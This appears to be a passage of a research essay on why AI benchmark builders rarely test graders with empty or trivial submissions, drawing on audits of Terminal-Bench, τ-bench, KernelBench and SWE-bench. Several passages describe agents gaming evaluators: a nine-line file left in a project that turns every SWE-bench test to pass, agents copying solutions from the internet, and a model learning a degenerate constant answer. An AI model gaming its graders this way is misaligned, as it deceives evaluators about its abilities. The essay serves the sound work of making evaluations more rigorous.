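If a repaired grader is checked against only one reference solution, the check can miss that the grader now rejects other valid solutions. Zhong and colleagues use one AI agent to attack the grader, a second to repair it, and a third to attempt the task honestly. They keep a repair only if honest work still passes. To save effort on KernelBench, they replaced the third agent with the reference solution. The repairs then blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and the check missed this because the reference solution did not load code that way.

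False rejection can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined the records from the construction of Terminal-Bench 3, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. No agent had honestly passed 125 of the tasks. A task like that might be at the limit of what AI can do, or its evaluator might reject everything, and the score is zero either way. They sorted the 125 using runs of the reference solution, attempts to cheat, and logs of what went wrong:

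| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution works, and no other explanation for the failures turned up | 78 |
| Not enough evidence that the task is solvable | 21 |
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| The task can be passed, but only by getting around the evaluator | 4 |

The records also include runs of an empty solution, which should fail. Such a failure can't separate the 78 from the 14 because, as Lue Chee Lip and colleagues point out, it rules out only the simplest weakness in an evaluator.

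A passing reference solution is limited evidence too. For 53 of the 78 tasks, the reference solution ran only once, so it might not pass every time. The same person also supplies both the reference solution and the evaluator, so a second solution by someone who has not seen the first would be a better check.

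## Why the test is often skipped

Benchmark builders rarely publish the score of a worthless candidate. The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* has an item, R.13, for reporting the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Nine of the ten benchmarks assessed with the checklist got no point for this item. The tenth, GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, got the point because its builders reported a search engine's score. A search engine tries to find the answer, so it is a degenerate baseline rather than a trivial agent, and under a stricter count GAIA would not have got the point either.

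The same assessments show what the builders did provide:

| What the builders provided | Benchmarks out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A usable reference solution | 6 |
| A human score | 6 |
| A measure of statistical significance | 1 |
| The score of a trivial agent | 1 |

Most builders had a positive control, but most had not published a negative control. Human scores were far more common than scores for trivial candidates, although human scores usually take much more work to collect.

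### Not run, or not reported

A zero on R.13 can mean that nobody ran a trivial agent, or that somebody did and left out the result. A builder who saw the expected score of 0% might have thought it not worth reporting. SWE-bench got a zero, but it requires some tests to fail on the unrepaired code, which checks much the same thing as a do-nothing run.

For τ-bench, "not run" is more likely, because its builders could hardly have overlooked a do-nothing agent that outscored a real one.

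*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices, one of which is stating the score that random performance gets. A benchmark earns the full 15 points for this practice only if it states that score for every task. The paper emphasises other problems. The builders of 14 benchmarks had neither repeated their evaluations nor reported any uncertainty, and 17 benchmarks had no easy script for reproducing the published results.

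Stating a random score is also easier than running a null-solution test. The builder of a four-option quiz can write "25%" without running the grader. Reuel and colleagues discuss whether a benchmark resists attempts to raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure, but they leave this out of their scoring, along with other matters that depend on context or that outsiders can't easily verify.

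Incident-Arena also counted only what was reported, and found no statement of two-way checks for any of twelve similar benchmarks. There is good evidence, then, that builders seldom report the test, but only indirect evidence that they seldom run it. Faults that a do-nothing agent would expose stayed in widely used benchmarks until outsiders looked.

Nobody appears to have asked people who build evaluators why they skip the test, so the explanations below are hypotheses. Some have much better support than others.

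### Cost

Evaluating agents is expensive. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or a little under $2 per run. Evaluating one agent cost an average of $13 on the cheapest of their nine benchmarks and more than $450 on the most expensive. They didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

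Most of that money presumably pays for calls to AI models, and an empty, constant or random candidate makes none. Zhu and colleagues ran the case studies for their checklist, including the do-nothing agent, on a single ordinary server, with one graphics processor for the experiments that needed it. Money was probably not the obstacle for τ-bench either. In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk about the checklist study, Kang points out that a billion-dollar company developed the benchmark and that even the best-funded AI companies make such mistakes. The benchmark's builders may still have been short of time, but a do-nothing run takes very little.

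Labour better explains why outsiders don't run the test. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built shared software for the job, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. The benchmark's builder has already done this work, but an outsider has to do it before submitting even one empty answer.

Effort is also a better explanation for skipping candidates broken on purpose. To estimate how many wrong kernels KernelBench had accepted, Zhu and colleagues had an AI model look for flaws in three kernels per task and write a test for each flaw, then checked the tests by hand. A builder with a deadline might reasonably put that off. Effort is therefore the weakest explanation for skipping the simplest null solutions, which R.13 covers.

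### Nobody expects an empty submission

A builder may assume that no serious system would submit nothing. Lehman and colleagues gave a similar reason for the sorting failure at Lincoln Labs, where people had written the tests with human programmers in mind. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide based on the building of Terminal-Bench, argues that experts in a field can find problems in a task but aren't used to thinking about how an agent might earn the reward without doing the work. This is the opinion of a practitioner who has reviewed many tasks, and it fits the τ-bench case, where the builders wrote the impossible requests expecting the agent to read the policy and refuse.

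The assumption is false, because real agents do submit empty and constant answers. The agent asked to summarise a book chapter for WildClawBench stopped without writing anything, and one model in training learned to answer almost everything with "Thought Process:". Some benchmarks even invite blank answers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, instructs agents to return an empty string when they can't find the information.

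Reuel and colleagues assume more broadly that builders make poor benchmarks because they don't know what a good one requires. Reuel told Tech Brew (2025) that "we never really put a focus on how to design them". Some of their findings fit this assumption. For instance, only three of the 24 benchmarks displayed a build status, a sign that the latest version of the code passes its own tests.

Weimer asked in a 2013 keynote whether an empty program could pass a test, but his audience was software engineers, and many builders of AI benchmarks may never have come across the talk. Kang complains that researchers have pointed out KernelBench's problems many times and the field has not learned from them. A builder who omitted the test in 2022 might not have known about it, but that is a poor explanation for a benchmark released in 2026.

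### An interest in good results

Researchers may skip the test because a bad result would embarrass them, for example if a null solution scores 38% on a benchmark they built or a crude method ties with one they invented.

The best evidence comes from another field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed this research in 2024 and found 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 (79%) had compared the new method with a weak baseline. They also found signs that researchers underreport negative results.

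McGreivy and Hakim's review shows that published comparisons tend to err in their authors' favor, but it doesn't establish a motive. The review counted articles that claimed a win, and a weak baseline makes a win easier to claim, so articles with weak baselines would be over-represented even if every researcher had chosen a baseline carelessly but honestly. Choosing a weak baseline is also different from failing to test an evaluator.

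Self-interest can also encourage testing. ComtradeBench and CogArena both report the scores that worthless candidates got on their own benchmarks, along with a fix. People who propose a new metric have a reason to find faults in the old one. Before Lyu, two papers had reported that random scores do well on affiliation F1. One proposed a competing metric, and the lead author of the other had co-written that paper. Lyu concludes that earlier checks by proposers had in effect reported the best of 40 to 50 random attempts, which makes a metric look far worse than a single attempt does.

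### Reviewers and inherited evaluators

Reviewers may not ask for the test. Authors who submit to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, fill in a checklist that covers matters such as reproducibility, error bars, computing resources and ethics, but not trivial baselines or worthless candidates. τ-bench passed peer review at ICLR, another leading conference, and KernelBench won a best-paper award at an ICLR workshop, but review didn't lead to a fix for either benchmark. ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone could check how often reviewers of benchmark papers ask what a worthless candidate would score.

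Adding a question to the form might not help much. The NeurIPS checklist already has one about error bars, yet BIRD and OSWorld both appeared at NeurIPS without any measure of statistical significance.

Once a benchmark is popular, later researchers adopt it along with its faults. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, got the lowest usability score of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed, 5.5 out of 15. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, got 11.0. Companies releasing new models reported results on both without mentioning the difference in usability. Reuel and colleagues guess that the companies expect reviewers to want many benchmarks and leave it to readers to decide which ones matter.

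The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a more surprising case. Kapoor and colleagues looked for benchmarks that measure what they are supposed to measure and cited the checklist study on this point, but still included τ-bench's airline tasks. The checklist study had already published the do-nothing result, and the two papers share several authors. The team now also has the cleaned set of 26 tasks described earlier.

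Kapoor and colleagues also used an agent from τ-bench's official code, and learned only after paying for the runs that its worked examples included actual tasks from the benchmark. They had to discard the results. The mistake shows how much people trust code that comes with a well-known benchmark, though a null solution wouldn't have found this leak, because the fault was in the agent.

After a few papers have used an evaluator, each new team has a reason to keep it, because changing it would make their scores incomparable with earlier ones. This explains why a fault persists better than it explains why the evaluator's builder missed it.

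### Nobody's job

An independent check of the evaluator may be nobody's responsibility. Peer reviewers don't run the code, model developers want a score, and benchmark builders move on to the next project.

Anomaly detection offers the best record of what happens then. After Kim and colleagues discredited point adjustment in 2022, researchers replaced it with other metrics. Lyu found that nearly all the evidence that these metrics were robust came from the people who had proposed them, and sorted 11 earlier studies as follows. "Independent" means that the researchers had not proposed any of the metrics or a successor to one.

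| Earlier studies | Tested the replacement metrics | Independent | Used no-skill detectors | Compared them with the best real detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two by proposers of metrics | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Three more by proposers | Yes | No | No or partly | Varies |
| *Navigating the Metric Maze* | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Four critiques of point adjustment or of the datasets | No | Yes | Varies | Yes |

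No study has a plain "yes" in every column. The independent researchers mostly examined the old metric, which the field was already abandoning. The researchers who attacked the new metrics had usually proposed a new metric themselves.

The gap is partly a matter of definition, because Lyu chose the categories and only Lyu's own study meets them all. Yang and colleagues come close, and their measurements are useful whoever made them. Still, most of the replacement metrics dated from 2022 or earlier, and no one without a metric to promote asked until 2026 how often random attempts would match real detectors under them.

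This explanation fits the available cases better than the others, because outsiders made most of the discoveries. Zhu and colleagues found the floor in τ-bench, and Qi and colleagues discovered GenProg's weak tests when they re-examined its patches. The explanation doesn't account for the builders skipping a five-minute check, though. The assumption about empty submissions seems a more likely reason for that.

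### Is the effort better spent elsewhere?

Some builders may reasonably skip the test because a clean result is weak evidence that people tend to treat as strong. Even the example report in the checklist study makes this mistake about a do-nothing agent's 0% score. A builder who copies that example earns the R.13 point but misleads the reader.

Builders might also prevent more scoring errors by spending the time on separating the agent from the evaluator instead of testing null solutions. On SWE-bench, an agent that changes nothing solves almost no tasks. But Wang and colleagues describe a nine-line file that an agent can leave in the project. The test software loads the file automatically, and the file changes every test result to a pass. Isolating the agent would have prevented this larger error.

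Checklists can also be satisfied without producing a good task or benchmark. Bercovich describes task authors who revise a weak task until it meets every item on reviewers' checklists and end up with a bad, artificial one. Reuel and colleagues concede that a builder could raise a benchmark's score on their assessment by meeting only the easy criteria, but they argue that the result would still be better than a benchmark that meets none.

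A null-solution test takes little time. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for writers of agent tasks, sets limits of two minutes for installation, six for the agent's work and three for the tests. A do-nothing agent uses almost none of its six minutes, so its run takes at most about five. For a benchmark of 100 such tasks, that is a little over eight hours of machine time, or less than an hour on ten machines, with no calls to an AI model. A script can repeat the run whenever somebody edits a task, which human auditors can't do. Tasks that need a large environment or a long test run will take more time, but the builder has to run the same tests for every real agent anyway.

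So the objection is a good argument against stopping at the null-solution test or describing a clean result as proof of rigor, but a weak one against running the test. Running it first also makes an audit more productive, since it doesn't take a skilled attacker to discover that an evaluator gives full marks to an empty file. Wang and colleagues' checklist includes an empty-response run and ends with adversarial tests before release.

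### Where the test is now a rule

The strictest requirement applies to people who write individual tasks. Abundant AI requires two automatic checks on every task: a do-nothing run has to fail, and the reference solution has to pass. The checks run during submission, so task authors can't forget them. Terminal-Bench has a similar no-op check.

Most published advice emphasizes good solutions more than worthless ones. Terminal-Bench's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* tells task writers to try the task themselves, run the reference solution and watch real agents attempt it, paying particular attention to failures. It also tells them to guard against shortcuts and leaked answers. Anthropic's advice on evaluations, described earlier, likewise recommends a reference solution for every task.

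Bercovich wants task authors to ask "Can you get the reward without doing the task?" and, if an agent has found a way, to explain what in the test or the environment allowed it. The guide doesn't name a do-nothing run as the first thing to try. Bercovich relies mainly on human reviewers, preferably people who could solve the task themselves and have built a task before. An earlier generation of Terminal-Bench assigned reviewers at random, and they could tidy up a task but often couldn't tell whether its underlying idea was sound.

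The guide does include an inexpensive test for the opposite fault, a verifier that rejects good work. The author temporarily adds hints to the instructions, such as the name of the method, and runs an agent. If the agent fails even with the hints, the verifier may be at fault.

For whole benchmarks, the guidance is voluntary. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting results for trivial agents, but builders face no penalty if they don't. The BetterBench website invites builders to fill in its checklist and submit their benchmark for assessment. Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept a benchmark as proof of compliance only if its builder has met certain criteria. That would give builders some reason to follow the checklist, but the relevant criterion is random performance, and a builder could meet it without testing the grader.

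Leaderboards enforce rules mostly on the agents. Terminal-Bench announced that an AI judge would examine every passing run in a submission for signs that the agent had exploited a loophole, most often by finding solutions on the internet. Submitters can dispute the judge's findings, and the team planned to release the judge so that they could check their runs beforehand. Automatic checks also look for altered settings, and the team relies on the community to report cheating that it missed. These measures protect the ranking from faults that a null solution would never trigger, but they reveal a fault only after someone has paid for the runs. A do-nothing run would reveal the simplest faults before the first submission.
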